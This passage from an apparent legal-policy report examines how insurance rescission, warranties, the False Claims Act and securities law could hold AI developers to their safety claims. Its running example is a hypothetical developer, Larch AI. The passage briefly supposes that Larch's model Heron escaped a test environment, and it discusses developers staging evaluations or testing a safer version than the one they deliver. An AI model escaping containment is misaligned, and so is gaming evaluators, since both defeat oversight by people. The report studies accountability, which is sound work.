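In *Pan Atlantic Insurance Co. et al. v. Pine Top Insurance Co.* (1994), the House of Lords later decided how important an undisclosed fact must be. Pan Atlantic, an insurer, had asked Pine Top to take on part of its risk. Pan Atlantic's broker reported losses of $235,768 for 1981, when the true figure was $468,168. The House of Lords held that a fact is material if a prudent underwriter would take it into account, even if it would not have changed the decision. The misstatement must also have induced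 the actual insurer to make the contract. Pine Top satisfied both requirements and did not have to pay.

The second requirement protects policyholders from insurers who would have accepted almost any risk. In *The English law of non-disclosure revised*, Fancourt and Gouge (1994) describe an over-enthusiastic underwriter who would have taken the risk on the same terms even if he had known everything. They argue that it would be unjust to let him avoid paying claims because of what a more cautious underwriter would have done. This may matter for AI, where an insurer eager to enter a new market could ask about safety tests and ignore the answers.

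Travelers relied on Illinois law. Under section 154 of the Illinois Insurance Code, *Misrepresentations and false warranties*, an insurer can defeat a policy over a false statement only if the statement appears in the policy or the written application. The applicant must also have intended to deceive, or the statement must materially affect either the acceptance of the risk or the hazard the insurer assumes. Because the statute joins intent and materiality with "or", an innocent misstatement is enough if it is material.

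A federal appeals court applied the statute in 2024 in *Grinnell Mutual Reinsurance Co. v. S.B.C. Flood Waste Solutions, Inc.* (FindLaw). The applicant was a new waste company run by members of the Flood family. On its application, the company ticked "None" for "occurrences that may give rise to claims". The older family firm had already sent a lawyer's letter demanding that two of those family members stop using the Flood name for a competing business, and it sued less than three months after the cover began. An underwriter testified that she would have rejected the application if she had known about the dispute, and the court let the insurer rescind the policy.

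The company had tried to defend itself with evidence of what individual employees of the insurer had been thinking. This did not persuade the court, because the Illinois test is based on what a reasonably careful and intelligent underwriter would have done. According to Miller Nash's *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)*, most other states require the insurer to prove that it relied on the false information, and some require proof that the applicant intended to deceive. Suppose that Larch AI reports Heron's refusal rate to its insurer as 98% because an engineer mistyped 91. Larch could lose its whole policy in Illinois but would keep it in a state that requires proof of intent.

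### How Britain scales the remedy

Rescission is a harsh remedy for a small mistake. When *Pan Atlantic* was in the Court of Appeal, Sir Donald Nicholls complained that English law offered only "all or nothing", when fairness would suggest adjusting the premium or the cover. Parliament changed this for business insurance with the Insurance Act 2015. Its first schedule, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, lets an insurer avoid the contract and keep the premium if the applicant misrepresented the risk deliberately or recklessly. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done if it had known the truth.

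If the insurer would have charged more, it pays only a percentage of the claim, which the schedule calls X:

X = (premium actually charged ÷ higher premium) × 100

In an example from the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer that charged a premium of £10,000 but would have charged £15,000 may reduce the claim by a third.

Suppose Larch pays a £200,000 premium for a British policy after giving the wrong refusal rate, and later has a covered claim of £4 million. The policy has no excess, so Larch doesn't have to pay the first part of a claim itself.

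| Larch's fault, and what the insurer would have done | Insurer pays on the claim | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless misstatement | Nothing | Insurer keeps it |
| Lesser fault; would have refused the policy | Nothing | Insurer returns £200,000 |
| Lesser fault; would have excluded claims of this kind | Nothing, but the rest of the cover continues | Insurer keeps it |
| Lesser fault; would have charged £320,000 | £2.5 million | Insurer keeps it |
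| Lesser fault; would have charged £320,000 and set an excess of £400,000 | £2.25 million | Insurer keeps it |

In the fourth row, X is 62.5%, so Larch loses £1.5 million of its claim. In the last row, the insurer subtracts the excess and then pays 62.5% of the remaining £3.6 million.

If the correct premium was fair, on average the British rule takes back only what Larch saved by its innocent mistake. Suppose that Larch has an 8% chance of a £4 million claim each year. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, is then £320,000. Larch's expected loss from the reduction is 8% of £1.5 million, or £120,000, which is the amount it underpaid.

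Rescission with a refund would cost Larch £3.8 million after a claim, or £304,000 a year on average. A strict rule like Illinois's therefore gives a developer a much stronger reason to check its answers, but it also means that one typing error can leave the developer without cover.

Whether Larch would gain financially from a deliberate lie depends on how often the insurer could prove it. If the insurer always could, Larch would expect to lose 8% of £4 million, or £320,000, to save £120,000. But if the insurer proved the lie in fewer than 37.5% of claims and paid the others in full, Larch would gain on average. This is the same comparison between gains and expected penalties as in the economic theory, with the lost claim as the penalty.

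The British remedies are also difficult to apply, because insurers have to reconstruct what they would have charged if the policyholder had presented the risk fairly. Weightmans' *Insurance Act remedies for a breach of the duty of fair presentation* warns that policyholders may challenge insurers' pricing models. AI insurers would find these challenges hard to answer because they have few past claims on which to base a price.

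The parties can also agree on a different remedy. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, drafted a clause that lets the policyholder pay the missing premium instead of accepting a reduced claim. With this clause, Larch would pay £120,000 after a claim instead of losing £1.5 million. It would pay only in the 8% of years when it had a claim, or £9,600 a year on average, so the clause gives an applicant little financial reason to be careful.

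### When the insurer loses

An insurer can lose its case if it asked a vague question. In *Starr Indem. & Liab. Co. v Monte Carlo, LLC* (New York Appellate Division, 2021), an insurer had asked a property owner about uncorrected fire code violations. Witnesses understood the question in five different ways, partly because a "violation" can mean either a breach of the code or the official notice that alleges one. The judges also observed that the question was a fragment without a verb. They ordered the insurer to pay for losses from Hurricane Sandy and a later fire.

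Questions about AI can easily be just as vague. If an insurer asks Larch whether an independent laboratory has tested Heron's safeguards, Larch can say yes, although the laboratory tested a version with an extra filter. To rule out that answer, the insurer would have to ask about the exact version customers use and any filters that differed during the test.

An insurer also has to prove that the truth would have mattered to it. In *Alexi Home Design, Inc. v. Union Mutual Fire Insurance Company* (2024), a New York Appellate Division case, a property owner had reported two apartments in a building that the insurer said had three. An underwriter stated that the premium would have been higher, but the insurer produced no rating guidelines or testimony showing by how much. The court found this evidence insufficient and the term "apartment units" ambiguous, since it could be read to exclude an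 unoccupied basement apartment. An insurer with no written rule about refusal rates could have the same difficulty proving that it would have charged Larch more for a rate of 91% than for 98%.

Union Mutual may also have waived its right to rescind, which an insurer can do by continuing to accept premiums after learning of a ground for rescission. It inspected the building in October 2016 and again after the fire, continued to collect premiums, and renewed the policy. According to Pasich LLP's *First Department Rebuffs Common Insurer Premium, Rescission Claims* (2024), the inspection was meant to confirm the number of units. The judges refused to rule for Union Mutual without a trial on whether it had waived the right.

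### Why false answers come to light late

An insurer seeking rescission, unlike one suing for damages, does not have to show that the lie caused the loss. Travelers would not have needed to prove that MFA would have stopped the May attack, only that the missing MFA mattered to its decision to sell the policy. This helps considerably with AI, where it may be very hard to show that a particular safeguard would have prevented a particular accident.

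But the insurer usually discovers the lie only after an accident. Travelers sold its policy in April and learned about the firewall after the attack in May. If ICS had not been attacked, it could have gone on without MFA, and Travelers might never have known. Discovery can take much longer. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025) describes an Illinois ruling that allowed the insurer Berkley to rescind a policy even though it asked the court to do so four years after the renewal application. Berkley had not known about its customer's undisclosed liabilities and acted promptly once it learned of them.

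The right to rescind can even discourage an insurer from checking developers' answers. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 100 developers like Larch for £200,000 each, and ten of them gave false answers. Checking all 100 would cost £1 million. If the insurer finds the ten and charges each the fair premium of £320,000, the extra premiums only cover the extra risk, not the cost of checking. If it does not check, it collects £2 million from the ten, rescinds when one of them has a claim, and expects to refund only £160,000 of that. The insurer therefore does better not to check, as long as it can count on the courts to rescind.

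Real insurers have reasons to behave better than this, including legal costs, the risk of losing in court and the damage to their reputation from refusing claims. Mansfield's remedy was to stop an insurer that had gone without information from objecting "after the event". The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB1967* (2017) would have barred rescission if an insurer chose not to obtain readily available information about named policyholders and drivers before it sold the policy. The current section 154 contains no such rule.

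A more direct solution is for the insurer to check the applicant's answers before selling the policy. Bortnick and Meer recommend external scans and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into the applicant's systems. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be testing the released model and inspecting its logs. However, an insurer that tests the model and sells the policy anyway may waive its right to object to what it found. This is fair to the developer, but it gives a cautious insurer another reason not to test. The contract could address this by listing what the insurer tested and which of the developer's answers it still relies on.

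### Who goes unpaid

Liability insurance pays people the policyholder has harmed, and those people had no part in applying for the policy. In 2013, a data breach at Cottage Health, a hospital operator, made thousands of patients' medical records public. The company paid $4.125 million to settle a lawsuit over the breach. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, then denied all cover and sought to rescind the policy because of the company's answers about its security, according to Inside Privacy's *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage*. Without insurance, a company with less money might have been unable to pay its patients.

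The Illinois Supreme Court had to decide between an insurer and an injured client in *Illinois State Bar Ass'n Mutual Insurance Co. v. Law Office of Tuzzolino* (2015). Sam Tuzzolino and Will Terpinas were the two partners in a law firm. According to a client, Tuzzolino had mishandled his cases and offered him $670,000 to settle any malpractice claim. Less than three months later, Tuzzolino renewed the firm's insurance and ticked "no" to the question of whether any member of the firm knew of circumstances that might lead to a claim. Terpinas found out roughly a month later and told the insurer at once.

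The court rescinded the policy for both men. It reasoned that Terpinas's innocence did not matter because the false answer had affected the insurer's decision to make the contract at all. The client therefore could not collect under the policy. Justice Kilbride dissented, arguing that the ruling would also leave Terpinas's other clients unprotected and that the harm to the public would grow with the size of the firm.

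Policyholders try to prevent this with a severability clause, which treats each insured person separately so that one person's lie does not affect the others. The firm's policy had such a clause, but it made the application's statements binding on everyone, so each separate agreement contained the same false statement. A better clause would bar the insurer from holding one person's knowledge or misstatement against another. Even this would mainly protect an AI developer's directors and employees. It would do little for people harmed by the company's product if the company itself gave the false answer.

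Compulsory insurance can protect victims more reliably. In Britain, drivers must have insurance, and section 151 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires the insurer to pay injured third parties in many cases where it could refuse to pay the driver. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver. This also gives insurers a stronger reason to check applications, because they cannot count on avoiding the largest claims. California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to carry insurance, so the public has no similar protection when a frontier developer makes false statements in an insurance application.

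### What insurers offer AI developers

Insurers began to limit their exposure to AI as possible claims grew. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for use in general liability policies from January 2026.

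W. R. Berkley's exclusion for management and professional liability policies is especially broad. It excludes claims over a company's statements and disclosures about AI, as well as claims over the use or development of AI. If investors sued a developer with this exclusion over a misleading system card, the developer would probably have to pay for its own defense. Broad exclusions also make the threat of rescission less effective at deterring false statements, because a developer loses little if its insurer rescinds a policy that would not have paid anyway.

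Specialist cover has developed alongside the exclusions. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI product performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard calls for independent testing and for evidence on matters such as data protection, security against manipulation, harmful outputs and reliability.

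These insurers rely less on a yes-or-no answer than Travelers did. If Armilla measures a model's accuracy before it sells a policy, a false accuracy figure on the application can do little damage. The developer's honesty still matters for facts that product tests do not reveal, such as past incidents, the origin of the training data and how staff use unreleased models. Most of this cover is designed for businesses that sell or use particular AI products, not for the catastrophic risks that frontier developers describe in their safety frameworks.

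The largest developers seem to rely little on insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic had both considered using investors' money to settle claims. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case, five times the $300 million figure. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers.

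Losing a policy of that size would be unpleasant for OpenAI but would not threaten its survival, and it would be a small penalty for a lie that helped sell a major product. Rescission is a more serious threat to a startup with few assets, especially if its customers require it to have insurance.

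## Broken promises to customers: warranties, government contracts and the Illumina settlement

A customer that has built its business around an AI model may prefer to keep the model and recover the difference between what the developer promised and what it delivered, rather than undo the contract as Travelers did with ICS. A warranty lets the customer claim that money without proving that anyone lied. However, leading developers' standard terms contain few warranties and cap what customers can recover. The False Claims Act gives the American government a stronger remedy, letting it recover three times its loss from a supplier that knowingly made a false claim for payment.

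### When a statement about a model becomes a warranty

Almost every American state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which covers sales of goods. Section 2-313 covers express warranties, which come from what the seller says or shows the buyer. According to the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a statement of fact or promise about the goods creates an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give one. But under the same section, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*, the seller's opinion or praise creates no warranty.

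The 98% refusal rate on Larch AI's model card could become a warranty because it is a statement of fact, unlike praise such as "Heron is a wonderfully safe model". A sample can also create a warranty that the goods will match it. If Larch showed a hospital a version of Heron with an extra filter and then delivered it without the filter, the hospital could argue that the demonstration was a sample.

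The hospital has a much weaker claim if it didn't read the model card until after signing, because the figure then played no part in the bargain. Buying through a reseller is less of an obstacle. In *Randy Knitwear v. American Cyanamid* (1962), New York's highest court let a clothing manufacturer sue a chemical company that had advertised its resins as preventing shrinkage, even though the manufacturer had bought the treated fabric from other firms.

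It is doubtful whether Article 2 applies to most AI models. The UCC defines goods as movable things, and courts have often treated software on a disk as goods. A customer of a hosted model receives no copy of the model, but sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, which looks more like a service. A company that downloads a model's weights has a better argument that it bought goods. Where Article 2 does not apply, a written warranty is still enforceable under ordinary contract law, but the customer may lose the warranties that the UCC adds automatically.

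### Disclaimers and damage caps

The UCC's implied warranties, which apply automatically, include a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. LexisNexis' *Drafting Landmines* notes that sellers routinely exclude these warranties. Under Section 2-316, the words "as is" are normally enough to do so.

An express warranty is harder to disclaim, because section 2-316 generally preserves it when a disclaimer in the same contract contradicts it. The official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains that express warranties come from the "dickered", or negotiated, parts of a bargain, and that a disclaimer on a form is "repugnant" to them.

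This protection depends on where the statement appears. Most commercial contracts have an entire-agreement clause, which says that the written contract replaces everything the parties said before, so courts usually refuse to consider earlier statements that would add to or contradict the contract. If Larch writes the 98% figure into its contract with the hospital, an "as is" clause elsewhere in the contract should not cancel it, but if the figure appears only on the model card, the entire-agreement clause will probably keep it out of the contract.

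Even a valid warranty may be worth little. Damages for goods are usually the value they would have had as warranted, minus their actual value. Suppose the hospital pays $300,000 a year for Heron, which would be worth that much with the warranted 98% refusal rate but is worth only $220,000 with its actual rate of 91%. The hospital's basic damages are $80,000. It may also have consequential losses, such as the cost of notifying patients after a data leak. Section 2-719 lets the parties exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which is hard for a business to show when its losses are purely commercial.

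### A buyer with doubts

A customer may suspect that a developer's figure is wrong and still want the product. *CBS v. Ziff-Davis* shows how a warranty can protect such a buyer. In 1984 the publisher Ziff-Davis put its magazines up for sale and gave bidders financial statements for them. CBS offered $362.5 million for twelve consumer magazines, and the two companies signed a contract in November. In it, Ziff-Davis warranted that the statements followed accepted accounting principles and presented the figures fairly. The warranties would survive the closing "notwithstanding any investigation" by either side.

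CBS then had its accountants examine the books, concluded that the statements were wrong, and told Ziff-Davis so on January 31, 1985. Ziff-Davis replied that the complaint had no merit and threatened legal action if CBS did not complete the purchase on February 4. CBS paid that day, after both companies agreed that neither was giving up any rights, and later sued for breach of warranty.

The lower courts dismissed the claim because CBS had not believed the statements when it paid. In *CBS v. Ziff-Davis Publ. Co* (1990), the New York Court of Appeals reinstated it by four votes to one. The majority focused on whether CBS thought it was buying Ziff-Davis's promise that the figures were true. The judges drew on Learned Hand's definition of a warranty as a promise to cover the buyer's loss if the stated fact proves untrue. They noted the irony in Ziff-Davis's position, which would have let it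 press CBS to close the deal despite CBS's doubts and then use those doubts to defeat the lawsuit.

Judge Bellacosa noted in dissent that CBS could have refused to close if the warranties were untrue. He thought it had knowingly made a business decision and "wanted to have its cake and eat it, too". He also worried that buyers would complete deals they knew to be flawed and then challenge them in court. This concern is reasonable, but a seller can avoid the problem by correcting the figure or refusing to warrant it. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed CBS's allegations were true and did not decide whether the statements were wrong.

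A warranty therefore shifts the risk of error to the seller. The hospital could hire a laboratory that measures a refusal rate of 93% and still sign a contract in which Larch warrants 98%. If the true figure is 91%, Larch has breached the warranty whether someone there lied or mistyped. A buyer can also investigate without the risk of waiver that an insurer faces.

In *Galli v. Metz* (1992), however, a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a buyer generally loses its claim if the seller itself reveals the problem before closing and the buyer goes ahead without expressly reserving its rights. A developer could use this rule by burying the correct figure in a long appendix sent to customers before they sign, so a customer should ask for a clause like the one CBS had.

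### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service* as of November 2026, Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to make the contract and that doing so will not violate its corporate rules. It provides everything else "as is". Customers must acknowledge that factual statements in the model's output may be false or misleading. The entire-agreement clause does not include system cards among the documents that make up the contract.

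OpenAI promises somewhat more. In its terms for federal agencies, it warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, approved those terms on April 30, 2026. The May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement for businesses contained the same warranty. The public agreement is now dated January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, and still excludes indirect losses.

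| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No warranty about where the data came from; no training on business customers' content | No warranty about where the data came from; no training on business customers' content unless the customer agrees |
| Performance | No warranty | Services will match the documentation in all material respects; no promise that outputs are accurate |
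| Safety tests and safeguards | No warranty | No specific warranty, but a promise to follow listed security measures |
| Limit on damages | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months, with exceptions for gross negligence and willful misconduct |
| Copyright and other intellectual property claims | Indemnity, not subject to the limit | Indemnity, not subject to the limit |

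OpenAI's customer agreement defines "Documentation" as documentation that OpenAI gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A customer could argue that this includes system cards, making a published test score a contractual promise. OpenAI could answer that the word means technical instructions, a reading supported by the agreement's mention of documentation as a place to find usage limits. A score also describes a past test and does not necessarily promise that the service will perform equally well for every customer. The customer's argument is plausible, but a business that cares about a particular score should not rely on that argument.

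The indemnities are the most valuable promises in these contracts. If a copyright owner sues a business over its paid use of Claude, Anthropic will defend the business and pay the judgment, even if the claim concerns the data used to train the model. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also expressly mentioned training data, while the newer agreements cover claims that "the Services" infringe someone's rights. These indemnities give developers a financial reason to be careful about the data they use. But they do not guarantee that a developer described its data truthfully, and a customer that discovers a false description gets nothing under them unless someone sues.

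The limits on damages weaken deterrence considerably. Suppose Larch uses similar terms, and its false claim about its refusal rate lets it charge the hospital $50,000 a year more than it otherwise could. If the most Larch can lose is one year's fees of $300,000, and the hospital has a 10% chance of proving a breach of warranty, Larch's expected loss is $30,000, so it gains by lying even if the falsehood costs the hospital millions.

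A customer that can prove a deliberate lie has better prospects. OpenAI's limit on liability does not apply to willful misconduct, and its federal terms also make an exception for fraud. Anthropic's terms have no such express exception, but they apply only as far as the law permits. California law, which governs them for most customers outside Europe, forbids contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also prevents a company from limiting its damages for willful injury. To avoid a limit on these grounds, the hospital would need evidence of what Larch's managers knew, which a warranty claim does not require.

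Both companies also send most disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never learn that a developer broke a promise.

### A clause for evaluation results

A large customer can negotiate better terms. The hospital might ask Larch to sign this:

> (a) Larch warrants that it ran the evaluations in Schedule A on the version of Heron that the Hospital will use, with the same safeguards, and that Schedule A reports the results accurately.
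>
> (b) If Larch changes that version or its safeguards, or learns that Schedule A is wrong, it will tell the Hospital within seven days and repeat the affected evaluations within 30 days.
>
> (c) Larch will indemnify the Hospital for losses and third-party claims that result from a breach of this clause, up to $5 million, despite any lower limit in this agreement.
>
> (d) The Hospital keeps these rights regardless of what it knew or could have discovered before signing.

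The clause covers several of Larch's failures. Larch breaches paragraph (a) if it reports 98% instead of 91%, or if the outside laboratory tested a version with an extra filter. Paragraph (b) requires new tests when Larch replaces Heron with Heron 2. Paragraph (d) gives the hospital the protection that CBS had.

But Larch could still run ten evaluations and put only the best three in Schedule A. It could also leave out Heron's escape in March, because an incident is not an evaluation. The hospital should add a warranty that the schedule lists every evaluation of the safeguards on that version and every known case in which Heron left a test environment.

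The indemnity also does little for the hospital if nobody there ever asks Heron about biological weapons. The overstated refusal rate then causes no accident, and the hospital's only loss is that it paid too much. Proving how much could cost more than the claim is worth. The contract could instead set a refund of 5% of the annual fee for each percentage point by which Schedule A overstated the rate. With a fee of $300,000 and an overstatement of seven points, Larch would owe $105,000. The parties should choose the percentage as a reasonable estimate of the lost value, because American courts refuse to enforce agreed damages that amount to a penalty.

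Larch will probably object to paragraph (b) because a developer may change a hosted model every week. It might offer to report only "material" changes, but then the parties could disagree about which changes count. A better compromise is for Larch to run the same 500 test requests after every change and report any fall of more than two points in the score. Random variation would typically move a 98% score by about 0.6 points in a test of that size, so false alarms should be uncommon.

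Larch should also have to keep the prompts, scoring rules and logs, and let an independent auditor inspect them. Otherwise, the hospital would have little chance of discovering a breach, however strong its legal claim might be.

### The Illumina settlement

Government buyers also struggle to discover false statements, but the False Claims Act pays insiders to help them. In July 2025, Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing systems, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about the security of systems it had sold to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023.

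In *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the Justice Department alleged that Illumina had falsely stated that its software met cybersecurity standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also alleged that the company had knowingly failed to build security into its design process, give its security staff enough support, and correct features that made the systems vulnerable. The announcement does not mention any successful attack. The government's complaint was that the product agencies had paid for was not secure, as they had been told it was.

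The case began with Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina who had managed products already on the market. She sued on the government's behalf in Rhode Island in 2023 and received $1.9 million of the settlement, or about 19%. No court found Illumina liable. The company denied the allegations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty, as SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports. The settlement is weak evidence about what Illumina did, but it shows that an allegedly false statement about technical safeguards can lead to a substantial payment even without proof of an attack.

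AI developers make many similar statements. A developer might tell an agency that it follows a published risk-management standard, stores model weights securely or monitors every internal use of a model. The staff responsible for the work often know whether these statements are true. Inside Privacy's *Latest Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement with Diagnostics Provider* describes the Illumina case as the latest in a series of cybersecurity settlements under the Act.

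### How the False Claims Act changes the calculation

The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or knowingly uses a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud. Ignoring the engineers' warning about Larch's scoring script could be enough, but an honest typing error would not be.

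A supplier that violates the Act owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty of between $14,308 and $28,619 (in 2025) for each false claim. Suppose Larch sends an agency twelve monthly invoices, and the agency pays a total of $2 million for a version of Heron that is worth only $1.4 million because its safeguards are weaker than Larch stated. The damages are $600,000, which the Act triples to $1.8 million. If every invoice counts as a false claim, the penalties add about $170,000 to $340,000, for a total of roughly $2 million.

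If Larch owed only ordinary damages of $600,000, it would risk no more than it gained by lying, so it would profit on average unless the agency was certain to win. A liability of $2 million would make lying unprofitable on average once the agency's chance of proving the lie exceeded about 30%.

The insider provisions raise that chance. A private person can file a lawsuit under seal, which keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. The insider ordinarily receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. In the example, an engineer at Larch could receive about $300,000 to $600,000. The Act also forbids employers from retaliating against employees who bring these cases.

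The incentive for a company to report itself is much weaker. A court may reduce triple damages to double damages if the company tells the government everything within 30 days of learning about the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation. On damages alone, Larch would save money by confessing only if it thought its chance of being caught was above two thirds. Kaplow and Shavell criticized modest discounts of this kind.

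### When a false statement is not material

The Supreme Court made some of these cases harder to win in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her mother and stepfather learned that many of the staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health insurance program, using codes for specific therapies and identification numbers for staff members' jobs. The parents sued under the False Claims Act.

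The Court held unanimously that such bills could be misleading half-truths, because anyone reading them would assume that the staff had the usual qualifications. A supplier can therefore be liable for a claim for payment that omits a violation, at least if the claim also includes specific details about the goods or services. An invoice from Larch for "Heron with biological safeguards" would meet this condition better than one that lists only an amount.

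The Court also called the materiality test "demanding". A requirement is not material just because the government called it a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay if it had known of the violation. Courts have to consider how the government actually behaves. If it regularly refuses to pay when suppliers break a requirement, the requirement is probably material. Paying a claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation is very strong evidence that the violation is not material.

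This could have become an issue for Illumina. The Food and Drug Administration publicly warned about vulnerabilities in some of the company's sequencing systems in June 2022 and April 2023. If agencies kept buying these systems and paying in full, Illumina could have argued that security did not matter to their decisions. The government could have replied that an agency may need a sequencer urgently, or that a warning about one flaw does not reveal the state of a whole security program. The settlement left these arguments undecided.

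AI developers may be able to use the same defense. An agency that relies on Heron for its daily work may find it impractical to stop paying when it learns that the refusal rate is 91%. It may keep paying for reasons unrelated to safety, but Larch's lawyers would cite every later payment. The government's knowledge can defeat a claim under the False Claims Act, even though CBS's knowledge did not defeat its warranty claim.

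### What federal buyers ask AI vendors to disclose

In July 2025 an executive order directed agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to obtain certain documents when they buy such models, including an acceptable use policy and model, system or data cards.

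In March 2026 GSA proposed a much more detailed contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Within 30 days of winning a contract, contractors would have had to disclose every AI system they used to perform it. On request, they would have had to supply existing documentation, such as system cards, on testing methods, known biases, limitations and performance. They would also have had to report security incidents within 72 hours.

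Two other provisions would have been especially important to Larch. One would have required a contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails in ways that affected lawful use or output quality. The other would have let the government test the deployed system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it would not have had to show the contractor. These tests would have made it harder to submit one version for evaluation and deliver another. The clause would have overridden conflicting terms in the developer's own contract, including an "as is" provision.

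The draft would also have barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, so it did not always favor stronger safeguards. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models to comply.

GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA first postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3. In June, GSA published a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and invited comments until August 3. GSA said it would gather feedback on this proposal before deciding what to do next.

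The revision made several concessions to industry. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped the contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system, and gave contractors notice and time to correct a problem before GSA could end a contract for cause. A developer might use the trade-secret exemption to withhold the test prompts and scoring rules that an agency needs to check a safety figure.

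*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that federal contractors would still have to pass the revised duties on to everyone in the model's supply chain, including its developer. This is difficult when the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download and has no contract with the federal supplier. In its comments, the Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, called the requirement unworkable for such developers (PSC, 2026).

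If GSA adopts testing rights like those in the March draft, agencies will have to be careful how they use the results. An agency that measures a refusal rate of 91%, files the report away and keeps paying for the promised 98% would give Larch a strong defense under *Escobar*. The agency would be in a better position if it promptly objected in writing, demanded a correction or a lower price, and recorded why it still needed the system.

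## Misleading investors about technology: Nate, Presto and SolarWinds

A company that raises money by misleading investors about its technology can face investor lawsuits, an SEC action and criminal charges. The main anti-fraud rules cover private share sales as well as listed companies, so they apply to AI developers that have not gone public. The SEC has used these rules against the founder of the startup Nate, the failing restaurant-technology company Presto and the large software supplier SolarWinds, with very different results.

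### Nate's automatic checkout

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to build a shopping app that would use AI to complete purchases on retailers' websites. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), contractors, usually in the Philippines, entered customers' orders by hand instead.

In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that contractors were then completing virtually every order. In June 2021, a Nate employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Nate began to automate a significant share of orders that autumn, but with simple bots that could use only the websites they had been trained on. Saniger had dismissed bots in his pitch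 to investors because they crashed whenever a shop changed its pages.

Nate raised more than $42 million. Two funds invested $4 million each in the spring of 2020, and a second round brought in about $34 million the following year. Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors in June 2021, the same month as the "essentially zero" message.

Before the first fund invested, its employee tested the app by buying something, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those people's orders quickly. He also told the engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with other employees. An AI developer that can recognize an evaluator's account could stage a test in a similar way.

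The news site The Information cast doubt on the technology in June 2022. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost all of their investment. The SEC sued Saniger in April 2025, and prosecutors charged him the same day (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Leiva (2025), a commercial litigator, describes the two actions as the first cases of "AI-washing", or exaggerating the use of AI, under the second Trump administration.

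Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). There appears to be no verdict yet. His lawyers could argue that he was estimating what the system could do, since his answer to the fund had conditions attached, such as a user base that represented the whole world. But if the SEC is right about the facts, that reading is hard to accept, because the fund had asked about the failure rate "today".

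### Which facts matter to an investor

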